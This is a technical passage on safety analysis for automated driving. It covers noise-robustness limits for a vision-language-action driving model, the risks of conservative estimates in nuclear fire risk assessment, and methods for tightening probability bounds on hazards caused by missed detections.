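Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, measure the downside of using a single limit on operating conditions. They test Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model: a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". They run it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, once unaltered and once with each of eight disturbances: four levels of random pixel noise (10, 30, 50 and 70), two levels of fog,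 a darker image and a brighter one. This gives 15,968 disturbed runs.

A noise level counts as safe if the planned path's average distance from the true path grows by less than 15%. The highest safe level over all clips is 50. The calculation is then repeated for each driving situation. The last column of the table gives the share of severe deviations among the runs in which a disturbance changed the model's explanation.

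| Situation | Clips | Highest safe noise level | Severe deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging to the right | 7 | 30 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |

Of the six situations with at least 30 clips, four tolerate the highest noise level tested, so their real limits may be higher. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a uniform limit of 50 wastes operating capacity in those four. Their explanation is that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out even in a noisy image, while following a vehicle requires a continuous estimate of distance.

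The numbers support this only weakly. On the clips that belong to one of the seven situations, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 m, 5 mm above the permitted maximum of 2.209 m. The overall limit was therefore set at 50, since the test included no level in between. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also redrew the clips at random 10,000 times to test how stable the limits were. Stop signals kept the limit of 70 in only 56% of the redraws, intersections in 58%, and passing in 87%. Right turns did best at 97.5%, but there the noise appeared to improve the driving, which they attributed to the small sample.

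A limit based on an average can be too lenient as well as too strict, so it is not an over-approximation either. In the seven clips where the car nudges to the right, perhaps around a parked vehicle, the safe level was only 30. Seven clips are weak evidence, but if the result held up, a uniform limit of 50 would permit driving that the 15% rule classes as unsafe. A sound uniform limit would have to be the lowest of the seven, which would waste more capacity than the average does.

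Relaxing the limit also looks less attractive when severity is considered. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sort the deviations between the disturbed and undisturbed paths into six bands and treat the top two as severe. By the 15% rule, stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping, but their share of severe deviations is four times as high. The bands measure only how far the path moved, and the study has no data on collisions or broken traffic rules. Even so, an engineer who raised the noise limit wherever the average error allowed it would raise it first in some of the situations where failures are worst.

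### Fire risk at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have argued for years over whether conservative estimates lead to bad decisions. Their probabilistic risk assessments use fault trees to estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core. Data on fires are scarce, so analysts often rely on conservative assumptions.

*Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models* (Saunders and Burns, 2014) recalculated the fire risk of three American nuclear plants using less cautious assumptions in ten areas, such as how much heat a burning electrical cabinet gives off and whether a fire keeps growing after the fire brigade arrives. Together, the changes cut the estimated frequency of core damage by up to about a factor of ten.

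Limiting the growth of fires lowered the estimate by 64% at one plant and by 1% and 4% at the others. The order of priorities also changed, because the assumptions exaggerated some risks more than others. At one plant, a fire in temporarily stored material or equipment accounted for about 5% of the fire risk under the cautious assumptions and about 40% under the least cautious ones, because the cautious assumptions had exaggerated the other fires more. If the total fell tenfold at that plant, the frequency of this scenario fell only from 5 to 4, on a scale where the original total is 100.

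Saunders and Burns worked for a consultancy that had developed one of the less cautious methods, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had declined to endorse. Their lowest estimates are also not the true values. One of them leaves out every scenario in which operators have to abandon the control room.

In *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, Siu, Coyne and other NRC staff reached a more guarded conclusion. They agree that an unrealistic fire analysis could distort comparisons between fire and other hazards. This matters because fire made up, on average, about 70% of the estimated core damage frequency in 20 reactor units that had applied to use risk-based fire rules. The three plant models they examined imply 0.06 to 0.30 fire-related shutdowns per reactor per year, whereas American plants had about 0.03. They add that an exaggerated number of shutdowns does not prove that the core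 damage frequency is exaggerated too.

Siu and colleagues' estimate of fire risk from past incidents depends on whether they include the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. If they include it, the estimate is slightly higher than the models'. If they leave it out, because plants have changed so much since, the models look far too pessimistic. They think the second view is probably closer to the truth, but they do not believe anyone can say with confidence how large the exaggeration is. They reject one of Saunders and Burns's arguments, that the number of fires was falling, because it has since been disproven. They also point out that the models omit some things that have happened, such as several fires at once, so a model can exaggerate the risks it includes and still miss others.

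A calculation by El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, needs no plant data. A safety system has two independent barriers and fails only if both do. The best estimate is that each barrier fails once in 1,000 demands, but a cautious analyst enters once in 100. During maintenance one barrier is out of service:

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability with both barriers | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
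| Failure probability with one barrier | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Increase during maintenance | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Share of annual risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 58% | 12% |

The cautious estimate is higher in both states, so it is a sound bound. But it understates how much worse the plant is during maintenance, so a manager who relied on it would see little reason to shorten those 12 hours.

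The same thing can happen in a car with two sensors. Suppose each sensor has its own detector with the six-frame figures, a hazard probability of 0.015 and a bound of 0.114, and the two fail independently. If dirt blocks one sensor, the true risk rises 66-fold, from 0.015² to 0.015, but the risk calculated from the bounds rises less than ninefold. A carmaker who used the bounds to decide whether the car may finish its journey on one sensor would underestimate the relative increase in risk by a factor of 7.6, the same factor by which the bound for a single detector exceeds its true hazard probability.

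## Tightening the bound

The analyst should tighten a bound only if it fails the acceptance criterion, because every way of tightening it adds an assumption that could be wrong. In the six-frame example with independent misses, the probability of at least two missed detections is 0.114, which is an upper bound on the hazard's true probability of 0.015. If the carmaker accepts 0.12, the analysis is finished. If the limit is 0.05 or 0.02, the analyst needs a tighter bound. Meeting a limit of 0.01 would require changing the car, because no valid bound can be lower than the hazard's true probability.

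In practice the analyst doesn't know the 0.015, but a lower bound is often easy to find. Missing the first two frames always produces the hazard and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the limit is 0.005, the analyst can skip refining the analysis and go straight to changing the system.

### A narrower pattern

The simplest option is to look for another necessary condition that is just as easy to count. In the six-frame example, one such condition is that the sequence contains two adjacent missed detections. In a hazardous sequence, the track is missing in at least two frames, so it is missing in some frame k ≥ 2. The track is missing in frame k only if the detector misses the vehicle in both frame k − 1 and frame k. Both frames exist because k ≥ 2, so the sequence contains two adjacent missed detections.

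Of the 64 sequences, 21 have no adjacent misses: one with no misses at all, six with one, ten with two and four with three. The new pattern flags the other 43, compared with 57 before. Its probability is

1 − (0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 10 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9³) = 0.046,

which reduces the excess factor from 7.6 to 3.0 and meets the limit of 0.05.

The gain depends on the detector. If a miss raises the chance of another miss in the next frame to 50%, the probability falls only from 0.160 to 0.148, because most of that detector's misses are adjacent.

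The same reasoning applies to the full braking example, where the tracker bridges nine misses. If the track is missing in 19 frames, the last of these is frame 19 or later, and the detector must have missed the vehicle in that frame and the nine before it. A collision therefore requires at least 19 misses, ten of them in a row. For a detector that misses 10% of frames independently, requiring ten misses in a row lowers the pattern's probability from 17% to about one in 80 million. Real misses cluster, so the reduction would be smaller for a real detector.

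However, the tighter pattern depends on the tracker's settings. If a software update makes the tracker drop vehicles after five misses, a crash can follow from several runs of six or seven misses, none of which reaches ten. The plain count of 19 would still hold after that update. Neither pattern is safe for a tracker that waits for several detections before it accepts an object.

### Computing the exact probability

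The tracker in the six-frame example needs to store only whether the detector missed the previous frame. It is a finite-state machine, so the analyst can compute the hazard's exact probability without listing the sequences.

Let Hₖ(m) be the probability that, after k frames, the detector has just reported the vehicle and the track has been missing in m frames so far. Let Mₖ(m) be the same for a detector that has just missed it. With independent misses at 10%,

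Hₖ₊₁(m) = 0.9 × (Hₖ(m) + Mₖ(m))

Mₖ₊₁(m) = 0.1 × (Hₖ(m) + Mₖ(m − 1)).

A detection leaves m unchanged. So does a miss straight after a detection, because the tracker bridges it. A miss after another miss adds one frame without a track. The frame before the start counts as missed, so the calculation begins with M₀(0) = 1 and everything else at zero:

| Frames so far | H(0) | M(0) | H(1) | M(1) | Two or more frames without a track |
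|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.8019 | 0.081 | 0.0891 | 0.0162 | 0.0118 |
| 5 | 0.7946 | 0.0802 | 0.0948 | 0.0170 | 0.0134 |
| 6 | 0.7873 | 0.0795 | 0.1006 | 0.0175 | 0.0151 |

The last column is the remainder after the other four, and it is 0.015 after six frames. The method scales well. For 150 frames and a tracker that bridges nine misses, the program distinguishes 11 lengths of the current run of misses and 20 counts of frames without a track. It therefore computes 220 numbers per frame, or 33,000 in all, instead of going through 2¹⁵⁰ sequences.

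The weak point of the recursion is the fixed miss probability of 0.1. Unlike counting the simple pattern, the recursion needs a model of how one miss affects the next at every step. For the detector that has a 50% chance of missing again after a miss, the analyst has to use a miss probability of 0.5 after a miss and 1/18 after a detection, which keeps the overall miss rate at 10%. The result is 0.090. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would report 0.015, a sixth of the correct value, even with the rest of the calculation correct.

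*Perception models* can allow for some of this uncertainty. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds them from detector outputs labelled with the true state. It gives the probabilities as intervals and aims for a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification. In the six-frame example, suppose the data support only the claim that the chance of a miss never exceeds 15%, whatever happened in earlier frames. An extra miss can never restore a track, so the analyst can use 0.15 at every step, which gives an upper bound of 0.038. But the claim is a strong one, because after three misses in a row the car is quite likely to be in fog, where the chance of a fourth may be far above 15%.

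Alternatively, the supplier can run the tracker's code on whole recorded approaches and count the hazardous ones. This needs no model of how misses depend on each other, but it needs as many recordings as any other count, and the supplier has to repeat it whenever the tracker changes.

### Splitting the problem and replacing worst cases

A carmaker normally accepts far fewer severe crashes than minor ones. If the analysis has only one pattern, "at least 19 missed detections", that pattern has to meet the limit for the most severe class. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest repeating the breakdown of the acceptance criterion for each severity class. The strictest limit then applies only to "at least 34 missed detections", the threshold calculated from the car's motion for class S3. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 10%, the probability of at least 34 is about four in a million,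 compared with 17% for at least 19. An error in a threshold matters more with this method, because the patterns with lower thresholds no longer have to meet the strict limit, which would have covered the error.

Splitting by scenario can help in the same way. If the car approaches the stopped vehicle at 8 m/s instead of 15, the most dangerous moment is still at about 2.5 m/s, so the threshold stays at 19 misses. But the approach lasts 80 frames instead of 150, and if each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of at least 19 misses falls to about three in 10,000. The combined bound is sound only if the scenarios cover every approach and the analyst doesn't underestimate how often the dangerous scenarios occur. Overlapping scenarios count some approaches twice, which can loosen the bound but doesn't make it unsound.

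More scenarios also require more data. A test of 30,000 approaches in which the pattern never occurs gives a limit of one in 10,000. If the supplier splits those recordings into ten equal groups, each group has 3,000 approaches and a limit of one in 1,000. The average of the ten limits is also one in 1,000, so the split makes the bound ten times looser.

Replacing a worst-case constant can also tighten the bound. The threshold of 19 is based on the assumption that the car accelerates at 1 m/s² whenever it fails to brake. If the acceleration can never exceed 0.5 m/s², the same equations give a shortest dangerous interruption of 2.34 s instead of 1.97 s, and the threshold rises to 23. The new constant must be an enforced limit, such as a cap in the speed controller that also works downhill, rather than the highest acceleration measured in a series of tests.

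The analyst can also multiply the pattern's probability by the rate at which the pattern leads to a crash, but this rate is easy to get wrong. The 17% that Czarnecki and Kuwajima found for 24 consecutive misses would be too low for the pattern "at least 24", since 27 misses caused a crash every time. The rate also has to come from sequences that the detector produces. In the six-frame example with independent misses, 13% of the flagged approaches are hazardous. Applying that share to the detector whose misses cluster gives 0.13 × 0.160 = 0.021, which is less than a quarter of the true 0.090 and therefore not an upper bound.

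The bound also has to allow for sampling error. If 13 out of 100 recorded approaches with the pattern are hazardous, the 95% upper confidence limit on the hazardous share is almost 20%.

### Learning from harmless sequences

The options so far depend on the analyst thinking of a way to tighten the bound. *Counterexample-guided refinement*, which comes from model checking, is a procedure for finding one. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) merges a design's states into groups to keep the search through them manageable. One group can lead to another if at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second, so the merged model allows every path the original does and usually more. The paper considers requirements that must hold on every path, so if the merged model meets one, the original does too.

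If the abstract model doesn't satisfy the requirement, the checker produces a violating path, and the program replays that path on the original model. One example is a traffic light. If "green" and "yellow" become a single state called "go", the merged light can stay on "go" forever, which violates the requirement that it always turns red again. The original light cannot do this, so the violation is spurious.

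The replay also shows where to refine. In another example from Clarke and colleagues, 12 states form four groups of three, and the merged model has a path through all four. On the replay, the only state the original can reach in the third group is state 9, which has no step into the fourth. State 7 has one, but the original can't reach state 7 on this path. The false path exists because the merged model treats 7 and 9 as the same state, so putting them in separate groups removes it. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a false path is computationally hard in general, so they look for a good split instead. The loop must end for a finite model, because a group with only one state cannot be split again. On a Fujitsu chip design that two other model checkers couldn't handle, their program found a previously unknown bug after three refinements.

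The procedure carries over to patterns of missed detections. Suppose the analyst starts from "at least two misses" and picks the flagged sequence in which the detector misses frames 2 and 5:

1. The analyst replays the sequence on the tracker model. The track is never missing, so the sequence is harmless.
2. The analyst looks for the reason, which is that the tracker bridges every isolated miss.
3. The analyst proves that the reason applies to all sequences without adjacent misses and removes those 14 from the pattern, leaving 43.

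In the next round, the analyst replays the sequence with misses only in frames 3 and 4. The track is missing only in frame 4, so this sequence is harmless too. If the detector reports the vehicle in frame 1, each frame without a track requires its own pair of adjacent misses. The analyst can therefore remove the ten sequences with a detection in frame 1 and exactly one such pair. The remaining 33 sequences are the exact cause set.

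Model checking stops when it finds a real violation. Here, real violations certainly exist, because a detector that misses every frame always causes the hazard, so the analyst instead stops when the pattern's probability is low enough. Starting with flagged sequences that occur often in the recordings makes sense, because removing rare ones barely changes the bound.

Generalizing from one harmless sequence to a whole class is dangerous. Concluding from the sequence with misses in frames 2 and 5 that any two misses are harmless would also remove the sequence with misses in frames 1 and 2, which accounts for 43% of the hazard's probability when misses are independent. A single replay in a realistic simulator is even weaker evidence, because a sequence that causes a crash in 17% of runs has an 83% chance of causing no crash in one replay.

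If the analyst proves that each removal is sound, the supplier can use the same recordings to choose the pattern and to test it. Every hazardous approach in the recordings fits every sound pattern, so the count for the chosen pattern can't be lower than the number of hazardous approaches. This guarantee fails if the analyst removes sequences without a proof, just because they occurred in the test and seemed harmless.

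### Finding the reason automatically

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, automate a related task, finding the decision that caused a particular failure. Their definition of a cause has three main conditions: in some run, the suspected cause occurs and the failure follows; in another, neither occurs; and in every run that resembles the first in the relevant variables, the failure follows whenever the cause occurs.

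The program uses an under-approximation to find the two example runs and an over-approximation to check the claim about every run. To find the examples, it searches a small subset of the recorded runs and adds more if it finds nothing. Any example in the subset is also in the full set. To check the claim, it merges similar states. If the claim holds in the merged model, it also holds for the recorded runs. If the claim fails, the failure may be spurious, so the program refines the model. It must not merge states that lead to different outcomes, such as two with the same position and speed but different actions, because it would then lose the decision it is looking for.

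With this method, the program analysed 80,000 runs of a simulated lunar lander in under 250 seconds. A constraint solver working on the unmerged data exceeded its 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs. The size of the first subset affects the number of refinements and the running time. For 1,000 runs of a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, one version of the program needed 28 refinements and about one second when it began with 1% of the runs, but two refinements and a tenth of a second when it began with 10%.

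A tool of this kind could suggest refinements to a safety analyst. In the six-frame example, misses in frames 1, 3 and 4 are hazardous but misses in frames 3 and 4 alone are not, so the tool could suggest including frame 1 in the pattern. The suggestion would still need a proof. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour look for causes only within a given set of runs, and they acknowledge that logs usually contain only some of the possible runs. Their algorithm is sound for the given set but may never finish.

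### Changing the car

Sometimes it is cheaper to change the system than to keep refining the analysis, and if the detector really is too dangerous, it is the only option. Larger safety margins, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention as one possibility, have an effect that is easy to calculate. If the planner leaves a gap of s metres instead of 5, the shortest dangerous interruption in the braking example becomes

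√(7s) / 3 seconds.

With a gap of 10 m, the car can tolerate an interruption of 2.79 s, which raises the threshold from 19 missed detections to 27. Doubling the interruption it can tolerate at 5 m takes a gap of 20 m, which would be a nuisance in a queue. The higher threshold holds only if the planner always keeps the larger gap. If it closes up to 5 m in heavy traffic, the threshold is 19 again.

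Changes can also create hazards that the pattern doesn't cover. A tracker that retains undetected objects for longer compensates for more missed detections, but it may also make the car brake for a vehicle that has already driven away. Keeping the car out of fog lowers the bound only if the car detects fog and can stop driving safely. Approaches in fog that it fails to detect still count towards the total. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's safety case assumes that the car stays within its permitted conditions, and they note that a complete one would have to analyse what happens when it doesn't.

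### Testing without a model

An engineer could also search for crashes without patterns, by running the complete driving software in a simulator. This is *black-box testing*, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish three uses of it: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It needs no separate model of the tracker or planner, so it can reveal a reaction delay or software bug that an analyst might leave out of such a model. Each crash it finds occurred in the simulator, whereas a flagged sequence may be harmless.

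A search that finds no crash doesn't prove that none exists. By the rule of three, bounding the crash rate at one in 100,000 approaches requires about 300,000 simulated approaches without a crash. At the 54 seconds per run of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulator, that would take more than six months on one computer. The simulated misses would also have to be as frequent and as clustered as the real ones. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous inputs more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The result is still an estimate, and it may be too low if the sampling never reaches some kind of failure.

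Deriving a pattern covers every sequence in the model, including those nobody would think to simulate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that it may be best to combine derivation with simulation. Engineers can inject error sequences between the detector and the tracker, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima did, or infer a pattern from simulated crashes where the software is too complex for a derivation. An inferred pattern is unproven, so it can guide the search for a bound but cannot replace one.

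### When to stop

The analyst can use two ratios to decide whether to tighten the bound further. The bound divided by the permitted probability is the factor by which the bound must be reduced, and the excess factor is the largest reduction that tightening the pattern can achieve. If the first ratio is 1 or less, the analyst should stop and accept the bound, using its upper confidence limit rather than the best estimate. If the first ratio is larger than the excess factor, the carmaker has to change the detector or the car. Tightening makes sense only if the ratio is between these two values, and the analyst should start with the option that takes the least effort among those that could achieve the required reduction.

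With a limit of 0.05, the bound for the six-frame detector with independent misses must shrink by a factor of 0.114 / 0.05, or 2.3. Tightening can shrink it by a factor of up to 7.6, so the adjacent-miss pattern is worth trying, and it turns out to be enough. For the detector whose misses cluster, the bound must shrink by a factor of 3.2 but tightening can achieve at most 1.8, so the supplier should improve the detector itself.
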